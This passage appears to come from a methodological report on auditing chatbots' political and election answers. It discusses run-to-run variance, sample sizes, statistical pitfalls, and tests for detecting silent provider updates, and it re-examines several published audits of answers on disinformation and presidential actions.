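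Messing found a similar result in real data. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Using the budget to ask every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added questions first.

Wang (2025) makes a stronger case for repeats in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many tests and pairs of models, he found that when he compared models question by question, variation between runs was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated runs cut the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. This is consistent with Miller's formula, in which the value of repeats depends on which source of variation is larger. But Wang's models mostly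 agree on which problems are hard, whereas chatbots from different companies may follow different policies on topics such as abortion and immigration. That would make SQ larger and repeats less useful. Only a pilot on political questions can show which source of variation is larger there.

The questions in a political audit are also rarely a random sample. If the auditor wrote all 20, the last column of the table describes other questions the same auditor might have written, which may be very different from what voters ask. Drawing questions at random from a long list that voters supplied would better support the general claim.

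Some audits don't need to generalise beyond the questions they ask. An auditor who asks for the voter registration deadline in every US state has covered the whole population of interest, so the only variation left is between days and runs. Keller and colleagues call accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the wider population of questions generalised accuracy. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so the auditor has to say which one a result is about.

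Questions can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. In a political audit, three wordings of one question form a group, and so do five questions about one ballot measure. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, keeping each question's wordings together.

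### How many runs are enough?

If an answer occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so an auditor needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. With five runs, the chance is 23%.

If an auditor sees no errors in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. For 50 runs on one question, that limit is about 6%. If 50 runs on each of the 20 scheduled questions produce no errors, the 1,000 runs together limit the average error rate on those questions to about 0.3%, but any single question could still have a rate of 6%. The 20 questions are also only a sample of those the auditor might have asked, so there could still be up to about 14% of similar questions that the service gets wrong every time.

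Comparing two services on one question takes more runs. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level.

| Error rates of the two services | Runs per service |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |

A permutation test needs a few more runs. With the schedule's 50 runs per question, the auditor would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 30%, if the runs are independent. Fifty runs are too few to detect smaller gaps on single questions, so the auditor can hope to detect gaps that small only by averaging over questions.

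Dependence between runs weakens all of these rules. Suppose a company gives 10% of accounts a version that names the wrong deadline half the time, and the normal version never does. The error rate across all accounts is 5%, so the rule gives 59 runs. With one run from each of 59 accounts, the chance of seeing the error is 95%. With 59 runs spread over five accounts it is about 41%, and with all 59 from one account it is 10%. The limit of 3/n also fails, because 59 clean runs from one account provide almost no evidence about accounts that have the other version. Differences between days have the same effect as differences between accounts. In the earlier example, 100 runs on one day were worth about 17 independent ones.

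### Common mistakes

The most common error is to count repeated answers as if they were new questions. In Miller's example, 20 questions with 50 runs each give a standard error of 6.6 points for one service's score on similar questions. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent in the textbook formula would give 1.6 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library of the same name that can group the repeats of a question automatically.

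Some published tests base their error bars only on the spread between reruns of the same tasks, which is a related mistake. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer's command line, error bars calculated this way did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

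Treating pairs as independent is just as misleading. Fifty runs from each of two services form 2,500 cross-service pairs. If the services' error rates are 10% and 30%, their answers disagree in 34% of pairs, and the textbook formula gives that figure a standard error of 0.9 points. But the pairs come from only 100 answers, so the actual standard error is about 5.5 points. The permutation test avoids this problem because it shuffles labels among whole answers.

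A non-significant result from a small audit is weak evidence that two services are the same, though auditors often conclude from one that they are. If one service answers a question wrongly in 10% of runs and another in 30%, the second misleads three times as many people, but an audit with five runs per service would find a significant difference only about 2% of the time.

An auditor who wants to claim that two services are practically the same should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Kaplan uses the 90% confidence interval to rule out larger differences, though he did not fix his own thresholds before taking the measurements. If the estimated gap is 2 points and the interval runs from −3 to +7, the auditor can rule out gaps of more than 7 points in either direction, but not a gap of 5 or 6. Xu and Wu sorted their questions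 in a similar way, using a threshold of 20 points. They found that 20% of the instruction-following questions had reliably changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 57% were practically equivalent, and 23% remained inconclusive even with 50 runs per model.

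## Detecting changes the provider makes during the audit

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline in 10% of runs during the first five days of a ten-day audit. The provider then updates the service without telling anyone, and for the last five days the chatbot is wrong in 50% of runs.

The noise floor is 0.18 before the update and 0.50 after it, which averages 0.34. An auditor who pools all ten days gets an error rate of 30% and a noise floor of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The extra 0.08 reflects the update rather than chance, because it comes from pairs of runs on opposite sides of the update. Pooling can also hide a real difference between chatbots. If a rival chatbot is wrong in 10% of runs throughout, the excess difference averages 0.08 when calculated day by day (0 before the update and 0.16 after), but only 0.04 when the days are pooled.

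An update can also create a false difference between services that the auditor questions on different days. If an update raised the error rate of two identical chatbots from 10% to 50%, an auditor who questioned one before the update and the other after it would measure 10% for the first and 50% for the second. Questioning both at the same time prevents this mistake, but the auditor still has to find the update to avoid pooling answers from before and after it.

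Updates are common enough to plan for. The 37 likely changes that Chauvin and colleagues found on API endpoints amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week audit of three services would have about an 18% chance of encountering at least one. Chat interfaces may well change more often, since Vasilyev found three changes in one month.

### Separating a changed model from changed news

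Answers about a campaign can also change because of events in the campaign. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, designed their questions to distinguish these changes from changes the provider makes. They queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 election questions and asked each in 22 versions, one plain and 21 with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". With 32 questions on other subjects, this came to 12,638 prompts. Collecting the data cost about $45,000, of which OpenAI and Google covered $11,300 with research credits.

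| Type of question | Number | Example | What should change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ("endogenous") | 158 | When the election takes place | A change to the model |
| Campaign ("exogenous") | 415 | Which candidate voters trust more on an issue | A change to the model, or news |
| Baseline | 32 | Mathematics, general knowledge and medicine | A change to the model that goes beyond elections |

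If a company replaces the whole model, answers to all three types should shift. If a candidate drops out, only the campaign answers should. If a company tightens its election safeguards, answers to both kinds of election question may shift while the baseline answers stay the same. (The fixed questions are a smaller check than they seem, because 113 of the 158 ask about the models' own policies and habits. The researchers asked those, and the baseline questions, only once a week.)

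The choice of models provided another check. Eight of the twelve had no internet access, so campaign news could not reach them unless the company updated them. Perplexity's model could search the web. The researchers created the other three by giving three of the offline models a Google search tool.

To put such varied answers on one scale, Cen and colleagues turned each into an embedding and measured its cosine distance from the average embedding of all the same model's answers to the same prompt. They then averaged these distances over groups of questions and plotted them by date. A lasting change usually appears as a step in the graph. But an update exactly halfway through the study would leave the old and new answers about equally far from the average, and the graph might show no step. Comparing each day's answers with those from the first week would avoid this problem.

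### Explained and unexplained shifts in 2024

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt changes, the clearest on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last occurred because the researchers had requested "gpt-4o" without a date, and OpenAI switched that name from its May version to its August version between 2 and 3 October. Among the offline models, only GPT-4o shifted.

The step on 3 September is harder to explain. Several Claude and GPT models shifted together, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The change was prominent in predictions and exit-poll questions but not in questions about the election process. It was mild. For example, both before and after that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote, but afterwards it began its answers with an apology.

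Cen and colleagues could not identify a cause. Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day, especially as the researchers had requested dated versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, 3 September, and may have edited other parts of their querying software at the same time, though this is only a guess. Still, when services from several companies change together, an auditor should check their own software before blaming the companies.

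Around 24 September, the offline Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on campaign questions but not on fixed ones, as GPT-4o's had on 3 September. An auditor who looked only at question type would have attributed the shift to news, but these models had no access to news. Cen and colleagues conclude that a change in the system had mainly affected campaign questions. They suggest that developers may sometimes adjust safeguards in response to events. An audit of only chatbots that can search the web has no offline models to help rule out news, so it needs a broader set of control questions.

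The answers also fluctuated from day to day without any lasting shift, more for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. The batching experiments showed that temperature 0 doesn't rule out randomness inside the model, and rounding probably explains at least some of the fluctuation. Cen and colleagues call the fluctuation poorly understood because they assume that temperature 0 does rule out such randomness.

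To save money, the researchers cut every answer off after 128 tokens, which also hid some changes. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool seemed unaffected by the step changes seen in the offline version, but many of its answers looked alike because they reached the limit while still restating the question.

The study measures change over time. It collected one answer per prompt per day through APIs, at temperature 0 for nine models and 0.1 for the three with the added search tool, so it has no baseline for the run-to-run variation that users see in ordinary use. Cen and colleagues wanted to study chatbots, but at the time the chat pages had tight usage limits and made it hard to switch off personalisation.

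### Control questions in a chat audit

An auditor using a chat interface can apply the same idea by repeating a few control questions in every window. Asking four control questions a day from each of five accounts gives 20 daily runs per service. If an update raises the error rate on these questions from 10% to 30%, comparing the day before with the day after will detect the change at most about a third of the time. Comparing the five days before with the five days after raises the chance to about 95%, if the runs are independent.

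Very easy questions make poor controls. If a chatbot gives the right election date in every run before and after an update, that question can't be used to detect the update. The auditor can use a pilot to find questions with fixed correct answers that the chatbot gets right only some of the time. The auditor can also track features unrelated to accuracy, such as answer length or how often answers open with an apology.

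The other services in the audit also act as controls. If only one of three chatbots shifts, an update to that chatbot is the likely cause. If all three shift on the same day, the auditor should first check the news and their own scripts and coding.

### Tests that need only the text of answers

Researchers have developed more formal tests, mostly to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really serving that model. An auditor can use some of them to compare the same service on two dates.

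Gao and colleagues' model equality testing compares two sets of answers and needs only their text, so in principle it works through a chat interface. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues evaluated, each check uses 250 answers from each set. Collecting one answer to each of that version's 25 prompts every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Model equality testing detects large changes well but is poor at catching small ones. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, some by training the model on one extra example. They scored each method by the probability that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Model equality testing scored 0.67. A simpler method, which compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, scored 0.88 but cost $332 a year.

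The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues uses 100 prompts and needs only one answer to each from the service. The auditor also generates 100 answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model on their own computer. The auditor then uses the trusted copy to score every answer by how unexpected its words are, and finds where the service's answer to each prompt ranks among the 100. If the service is running the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

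Zhu and colleagues tested cases in which a company secretly sends some share of requests to an altered model. Averaged over all possible shares, their test caught a hidden system prompt designed to break the model's safety rules 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 75% to 82% for model equality testing with the same number of requests. Neither test reliably detected a model that the company had compressed only slightly (from 16 to 8 bits per number). Model equality testing also flagged one service in 100% of trials because its answers lacked a space at the beginning. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged that service in 21% of trials.

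The rank-based test requires a copy of the model, so it can't be used on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a more promising test for chat interfaces in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which ones they pick most differs from one model to another.

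For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often each option came up on the two sides. For example, if a chatbot picks the number 7 in 30 of 50 runs one week and 20 of 50 the next, the p-value is about 0.046. The method then combines the p-values from five prompts, giving the most weight to very small ones, so a clear change on one prompt can outweigh the lack of change on the others.

Miao and colleagues tested each of four models against itself and 15 others. With 50 answers to each of five prompts, they reached the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time for every model. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus up to 96 cents for an initial set of 5,000 reference answers. With only ten answers per prompt, they were still correct 97.8% of the time for a DeepSeek model and 91.5% for a GLM model.

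These figures are for swapping one model for another, and a minor update to the same model could be much harder to detect. Miao and colleagues ran the test only through APIs and on open models they hosted themselves. The test can also detect changes to settings such as the system prompt, even when the model is the same. This is a drawback for someone checking which model a reseller is using, but a chatbot auditor wants to know about such changes too.

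### Tests that need token probabilities or temperature control

Log-probability tracking is far cheaper than any test on full answers. Chauvin and colleagues sent each API the single letter "x" and asked for one token and the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these values fluctuate a little, so the method averages them over repeated requests and compares the averages from two periods with a permutation test.

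The log-probability test scored 0.92 on the altered models, and an hourly request would cost about 14 cents a year. Chauvin and colleagues built both the test and the collection of altered models, so an independent comparison would be useful. The test needs log probabilities, which are often unavailable. Only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them, and chat pages generally don't show them.

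Much of the same team later removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. To find them, they send random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers don't all start with the same token. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to measure how often each token appears, and three times each at every later check. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

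On a similar set of altered models, this method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year, while model equality testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, though the endpoints were not the same.

The near-tie method needs a temperature at or close to 0, which GPT-6 Astra and several other current models don't allow. Both this method and log-probability tracking work through APIs, so neither can detect changes to a chat page's own system prompt, search tool or filters.

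| Method | Access needed | Size of one check | Measured power | Usable in a chat interface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control questions | Ordinary answers | For example, 100 runs before and 100 after | About 95% for a rise from 10% to 30% (calculated) | Yes |
| Model equality testing | Ordinary answers | 250 answers per side | 0.67 on small changes | Yes, but changes of style set it off |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Ordinary answers and a copy of the model | 100 answers, plus 10,000 from the copy | 86% to 90% for a hostile system prompt | Not for closed models |
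| Choices from short lists | Short answers | 250 answers, plus a stored reference set | Over 99.5% for whole-model swaps | Probably, but untested |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 one-token answers per side | 0.92 on small changes | No |
| Near-tied first tokens | Temperature near 0 | 15 one-token answers, plus a stored reference set | 0.90 on small changes | No |

### What version names guarantee

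*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known early study of drift, found that the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved quite differently from the March versions. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly labeled as different versions. The study therefore showed that a new release can behave differently, but not that OpenAI had altered a model without changing its name.

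A provider can change the model behind an undated name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in October 2024. Dated names seem safer. Researchers who tracked log-probabilities on 19 OpenAI endpoints found no changes over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed smaller changes. A company can also redirect requests for a specific model to a different one. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which sells access to open models, redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. It announced this in its changelog, but an auditor who recorded only the requested name would have missed it.

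OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code for the configuration behind a model, is more informative than the model's name. If the code changes during the audit, there is good reason to compare the answers from before and after. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because outsiders can't check what the code covers. People using the chat page don't normally see the code.

It makes sense to record every name, code and release note, and to investigate the date of any change in them. Even if none of them change, the service may have.

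### Which answers changed?

An auditor may know that a service changed on a certain date without knowing which of its political answers changed. Xu and Wu compared single answers from before and after with their 50 runs per question, and showed that the single answers are unreliable evidence of which ones changed.

One study counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved significantly and by at least 20 percentage points. To check for false alarms, the researchers shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the procedure each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the procedure found no changed questions. With the real labels, it found 457 changes across three pairs of models.

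Xu and Wu then picked one answer per question at random from each model. Of the 457 real changes, the single answers showed 207 in the right direction and 18 in the wrong direction, and showed no change for the other 232. The single answers switched between correct and incorrect 396 times, and only 52% of these switches matched a real change in the same direction. A journalist who asked each question once before and once after an update would have missed about half of the real changes, and nearly half of the changes reported would have been unconfirmed or wrong.

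Even with 50 runs, the significance test hardly ever detected a change of less than 15 points, so lowering the minimum change from 20 points to 10 added very few questions. If an update splits an audit's 50 runs per question into 25 before and 25 after, the auditor can expect to notice a rise in errors from 10% to 50%, but would miss a rise from 10% to 30% more often than not.

The way the auditor codes answers can also determine whether the audit detects a change. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under looser marking that allowed for differences in formatting. Something similar could happen in a political audit if an update made a chatbot add headings or apologies without changing its positions.

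The way answers are coded can also affect measurements of slower political drift. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks. According to Vasilyev, it found a small drift to the right in political answers, often at the time of new releases, and more hedging over time. These findings may be connected, because if a chatbot starts out left of centre and begins to hedge, its average score moves right, towards the middle, even if it never takes a right-wing position. Reporting the share of hedged answers separately from the stance of the rest would help to show whether hedging explains the drift.

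### Splitting the data at the break

An auditor who finds a change should split the data at that date and analyse the two periods separately. For the chatbot with the wrong deadlines, the auditor would report an error rate of 10% and a noise floor of 0.18 for the first five days, then 50% and 0.50 for the rest, because the overall error rate of 30% describes neither period. The auditor should also compare the chatbot with other services separately for each period. If readers want one figure for the whole campaign, the auditor can average the two periods' figures, weighted by length, and state that the service changed partway through.

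In a gradual rollout, one account can get the new version two weeks before another, so the auditor should plot each account's answers separately before choosing a single change date for all of them.

An ordinary before-and-after comparison is fine if the date of a suspected change came from outside the answers, such as from a release note or a new menu on the page. If the auditor chose the date by looking through the answers for the biggest jump, the same test produces far too many false positives. Ten days of answers have nine possible breaks between days. If the auditor tests all nine at the 5% level and the service never changed, the chance of at least one significant result is about 25%.

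A permutation test can correct for this if it includes the search:

1. Compare the periods before and after each possible break, and record the largest difference, measured in standard errors.
2. Shuffle the order of the days, keeping each day's answers together.
3. Search the shuffled days for their largest difference in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled days produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

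Shuffling whole days accounts for ordinary variation between days, but it limits how low the p-value can go in a short audit. With ten days of data, a perfectly clear break in the middle can give a p-value as low as 2/252, or 0.008. For a break after the first day, the lowest possible value is 2/10, because the one day that differs would fall first or last in a fifth of all shuffles. An auditor who suspects a change that early, or near the end, needs more days of data.

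Even when a test detects a change, the estimate of its size will tend to be too large, because the auditor chose the date at which the gap was widest. The auditor can avoid this by using only the control questions to find the date, then measuring the change on the political questions. Chance jumps in the political answers then can't affect the choice of date, so the estimate needs no correction for the search. But this works only if the update affects the control questions, and some of the shifts in 2024 affected little besides the questions about the campaign.

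Vasilyev handled one of the three changes of September 2026 similarly. He had noticed several days of unusual answers, but for his significance test he split the month at the date the company released a new model. This grouped four ordinary days with the unusual ones, which diluted the difference, but 11 of the 12 measures he tested still differed significantly.

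## What repeated audits of political answers have found

Few researchers have repeatedly put the same political questions to the same chat interfaces, but two audits have done so. In October 2023, two people typed the same 28 questions into Bing Chat, and the accuracy of the answers they got differed on more than half of them. In the autumn of 2026, two runs of the same Claude model gave opposite verdicts on a president's action less than 1% of the time. Chatbots may have become far more consistent between the two audits, but these figures can't show it, because the first counts differences in accuracy and the second counts opposite verdicts.

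### Four people, three chatbots and 28 questions

The earlier audit, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), tested Perplexity, Google's Bard (since replaced by Gemini) and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The researchers wrote 28 questions, such as whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, and agreed on the correct answer to each. Three of them and a student assistant typed every question into every chatbot by hand, each time in a new chat. They worked from the University of Bern's network at around the same time. This gave 336 answers (28 questions × 3 chatbots × 4 people).

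Two coders marked each answer as true, partly true, false or missing. Bard's answers were fully true 73% of the time, Perplexity's 64% and Bing Chat's 56%.

To measure consistency, the researchers compared the agents in pairs. They used the Hamming loss, which here is simply the share of the 28 questions on which two agents' accuracy codes differ. The article's text names these pairs:

| Pair | Reported difference | Questions out of 28 |
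|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, agents 2 and 4 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Bard, agents 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Bing Chat, agents 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 15 |
| Bing Chat, agent 2, and Perplexity, agent 3 | 0.60 | 17 |

Makhortykh and colleagues overstate their result when they write that users are likely to get "fundamentally different interpretations" more than half of the time. The 53% comes from the worst of 18 same-chatbot pairs, and it counts a change from "true" to "partly true" as much as a change from "true" to "false". For instance, the chatbots' figures for Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000, and the researchers accepted anything from 120,000 to 240,000, so two almost identical figures on either side of a limit could get different codes. But other differences were serious. Bard's answer to one agent was that Ukraine had not committed genocide in Donbas, and its answer to another was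 that Ukraine might have.

The coders also recorded whether each answer rebutted the Russian version of events. Two Bard agents differed on this for 14 of the questions, or half. About 53 of Bard's answers mentioned the Russian version, and only about four of those failed to rebut it. So in at least ten of the 14 differences, one agent's answer rebutted the Russian version and the other's didn't mention it.

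### Was it only sampling?

Makhortykh and colleagues consider built-in randomness the most likely cause of the variation. If they are right, and each chatbot's runs were exchangeable, all pairs of agents on the same chatbot should have the same expected difference. The 3% and 53% figures don't contradict this, because they come from different chatbots, and Perplexity may just have been steadier than Bing Chat. It is more useful to compare Bing Chat's six pairs with one another.

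The figures for named pairs put Bing Chat's average difference between agents roughly between 27% and 54%. Agents 1 and 2 had different codes 15 times, and no pair differed more often, so the average was at most 15, or 54%. Each time agents 1 and 2 differed, agent 3 must have differed from at least one of them, so its differences from the two add up to at least 15. The same is true of agent 4. The six pairs therefore had at least 45 differences in total, which is an average of at least 7.5 per pair, or 27%.

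Whether 15 differences between agents 1 and 2 are unusual depends on where in this range the average lies. Suppose one agent's code differed from the other three on 18 questions, and all four agreed on the remaining ten. The average difference would be 32%, and a pair would typically differ on about nine questions. If the agents were exchangeable, the chance of some pair reaching 15 would be about 2%, so something besides sampling would probably have contributed to the difference between agents 1 and 2. If the average was close to 50%, a pair with 15 differences would be unremarkable.

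Anyone with the coded answers could settle this with a permutation test. They would shuffle Bing Chat's four codes for each question among the four agents, recalculate the six differences between pairs of agents, and repeat this many times to count how often the largest difference is at least 15. Shuffling doesn't change the average difference, only how evenly the differences are spread across the pairs.

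There is one hint that the runs differed by more than chance. Bing Chat's agent 2 is in the pair that differed most among agents using the same chatbot, and in the pair that differed most overall. It is also in the pair with the largest reported difference in mentions of the Russian version (46%, with a Perplexity agent). But these comparisons all use the same 28 answers from agent 2, so if those answers were unusual by chance, that would affect every comparison.

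Even a clear result would not reveal the cause. Each person asked each chatbot each question only once, so the person, the browser, any account and the exact time all changed together. If each person had asked every question twice, the researchers could have checked whether answers to the same person were more alike than answers to different people.

Coding errors probably added some of the variation, but they can't explain most of it. The two coders had a kappa of 0.78 on accuracy. Given how often they used each code, this means that they disagreed on roughly 10% to 12% of the answers they both coded. They then discussed their disagreements and rechecked their work, so the final error rate was presumably lower. Even without that improvement, the correction for yes/no codes would only lower Bing Chat's minimum from 27% to about 20%.

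The researchers also tested whether accuracy depended on the chatbot, using a chi-squared test on all 336 answers (χ² = 20.1, p = 0.002). This test treats four answers to the same question as independent. If the four always agreed, there would be only 84 independent answers, χ² would fall to 5.0 and p would rise to 0.54. Even a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question would raise p to about 0.05.

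That correction is too strict, because all the chatbots answered the same questions, so some of the variation between questions cancels out. For a claim about these 28 questions alone, the original test is, if anything, too conservative. If two runs differ on whether the answer is fully true about 30% of the time, the 17-point gap between Bard and Bing Chat is more than three standard errors. Bard very likely did better on this list in that month, but it is much less certain that it would have done better on another list of disinformation topics.

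### One answer per question is not enough to measure change

Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, compared chatbot answers from October 2023 and May 2024, using the same 28 questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian. They analysed 504 answers (28 questions × 3 chatbots × 3 languages × 2 dates). Because they had only one answer for each combination, they could not separate run-to-run variance from any of the changes they report.

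The English results show how much this matters, because four agents had asked the same questions in October 2023.

| Chatbot | October 2023, one agent | October 2023, average of four agents | May 2024, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, then Gemini | 64% | 73% | 75% |
| Bing Chat, then Copilot | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 61% | 64% | 96% |

Google's chatbot improved by 11 points and Microsoft's by 18 when the starting point is the single agent, but by 2 and 8 points when it is the average of four agents. Perplexity's improvement hardly depends on the starting point.

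With a noise floor of 30% for "fully true or not", the difference between two single-agent scores on 28 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so changes of less than 20 points could easily be chance. In the other two languages, the accuracy rates were:

| Chatbot | Russian, 2023 to 2024 | Ukrainian, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, then Gemini | 56% to 25% | 96% to 61% |
| Bing Chat, then Copilot | 46% to 57% | 64% to 54% |
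| Perplexity | 4% to 82% | 64% to 89% |

Google's two declines and Perplexity's two gains are too large to be just noise. Perplexity's 4% reflects its trouble writing Russian at all in 2023, when it failed to answer 86% of the questions properly. Copilot's changes in all three languages are within the margin.

The measured accuracy also depends on whether refusals are counted. In May 2024, Copilot gave no usable answer to a quarter of the English questions. It answered the other 21, and 18 of those answers were fully true. That is 86% of the questions it answered, but 64% of all the English questions.

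### A repeat in 2025, with rarer errors

Some of the same researchers ran another audit through chat interfaces on 22 April 2025, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). Four agents in Manchester and four in Bern each asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions about claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites, which produced 416 answers.

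Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Two runs of ChatGPT, Copilot or Grok differed on this 3% to 4% of the time, and two runs of Gemini 17% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues note that this looks much lower than the earlier 53%. They suggest the models may have improved, but add that the questions were also different.

The comparison is between an average and a maximum, and between a yes/no code and a code with four levels. The figures are also low because a chatbot that almost never supports a false claim can almost never differ between runs on whether it supports one. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and the other three chatbots gave seven between them. Even if each of those seven had come from a different combination of chatbot and question, the average difference between runs would have been only 4.5%.

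These three chatbots were accurate nearly all the time. The observed 3% to 4% is close to that ceiling, so when one of them did support a false claim, most of its other runs probably rejected it. Asking again would probably have produced a correct answer.

### Presidents' actions, scored twice a day

Vasilyev has published the most detailed record so far of how answers from a chat interface vary over time. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he submitted two prompts twice a day to five configurations: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. One prompt listed 40 presidential actions, from the 2009 stimulus to the 2026 intervention in Venezuela. The chatbot had to score each action's effect over 50 years on a scale from −5 to +5, and add a confidence rating and a comment of up to 100 characters. The other prompt listed 15 hypothetical reforms,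 such as expanding the House of Representatives, to score from 1 to 5.

On the actions, two same-day runs of one configuration differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs of different configurations differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except that the two Opus settings differed by only 0.38. Two runs of the same Opus setting differed by about as much, so the excess difference between the settings is close to zero.

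Vasilyev also gives averages for each presidency, from which the excess differences follow by subtraction.

| Actions of | Two configurations | Two runs of one configuration | Excess difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Trump, first term | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Biden | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Trump, second term | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| All 40 actions | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

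About half of the average gap between chatbots is therefore run-to-run variance. The chatbots appear to disagree most about Trump's first term, but their scores for it also vary most from run to run. After subtracting this variance, the remaining gap is slightly larger for Biden's actions, although with nine actions in each group, the order could easily be due to chance.

The same subtraction applies to outright reversals, which occurred in 4.3% of same-day pairs of different configurations. The mean of the five noise floors is between 1.3% and 1.9%, so chance accounts for roughly 30% to 45% of the reversals.

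All five configurations broadly agreed. Their average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. Vasilyev points out that models trained on similar data can share the same errors, so their agreement doesn't make the scores right. The averages may also depend on the list of actions, which Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, helped to choose.

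### The jump overnight

The two runs on each day listed the actions in the same random order, which changed daily. For every configuration, runs from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs from the same day. Except for Mistral, the difference then grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points over 24 days. Even 25 days apart, two runs of Gemini, Sonnet or Opus differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the same-day difference between most pairs of configurations.

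Vasilyev attributes the overnight jump mainly to the new order, because one more day of news is unlikely to change a verdict on a law from 2010. That seems right and fits Zhu and Zhang's finding that waiting overnight made almost no difference when the requests stayed the same. But two runs a minute apart may also have shared a server or a version of the model. Using two orders each day, and running one twice, would have separated these explanations.

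The excess difference depends on whether each chatbot reacts to the order in its own way. A voter would never list 40 actions in exactly the auditor's order, so for a voter the effect of the order is another source of random variation. If the chatbots do react differently, adding that effect to the noise floors would lower the average excess from 0.38 to somewhere between 0.18 and 0.30.

### Three changes that users could hardly see

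Vasilyev found three periods in which a service's scores or comments shifted. To test each one, he reduced every day to a single value, such as average comment length, and shuffled whole days instead of individual scores.

Each day he asked Claude Sonnet 5 when its training data ended. The answer was usually January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it was August 2026. On those six days the model's comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0, it rated the reforms as less important and less contested, and it gave the actions a score of zero about twice as often. He left out 28 September, when the model gave both dates, and compared the six days with every possible choice of six from the remaining 29. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the 475,020 possible choices gave a difference in comment length as large as the real one.

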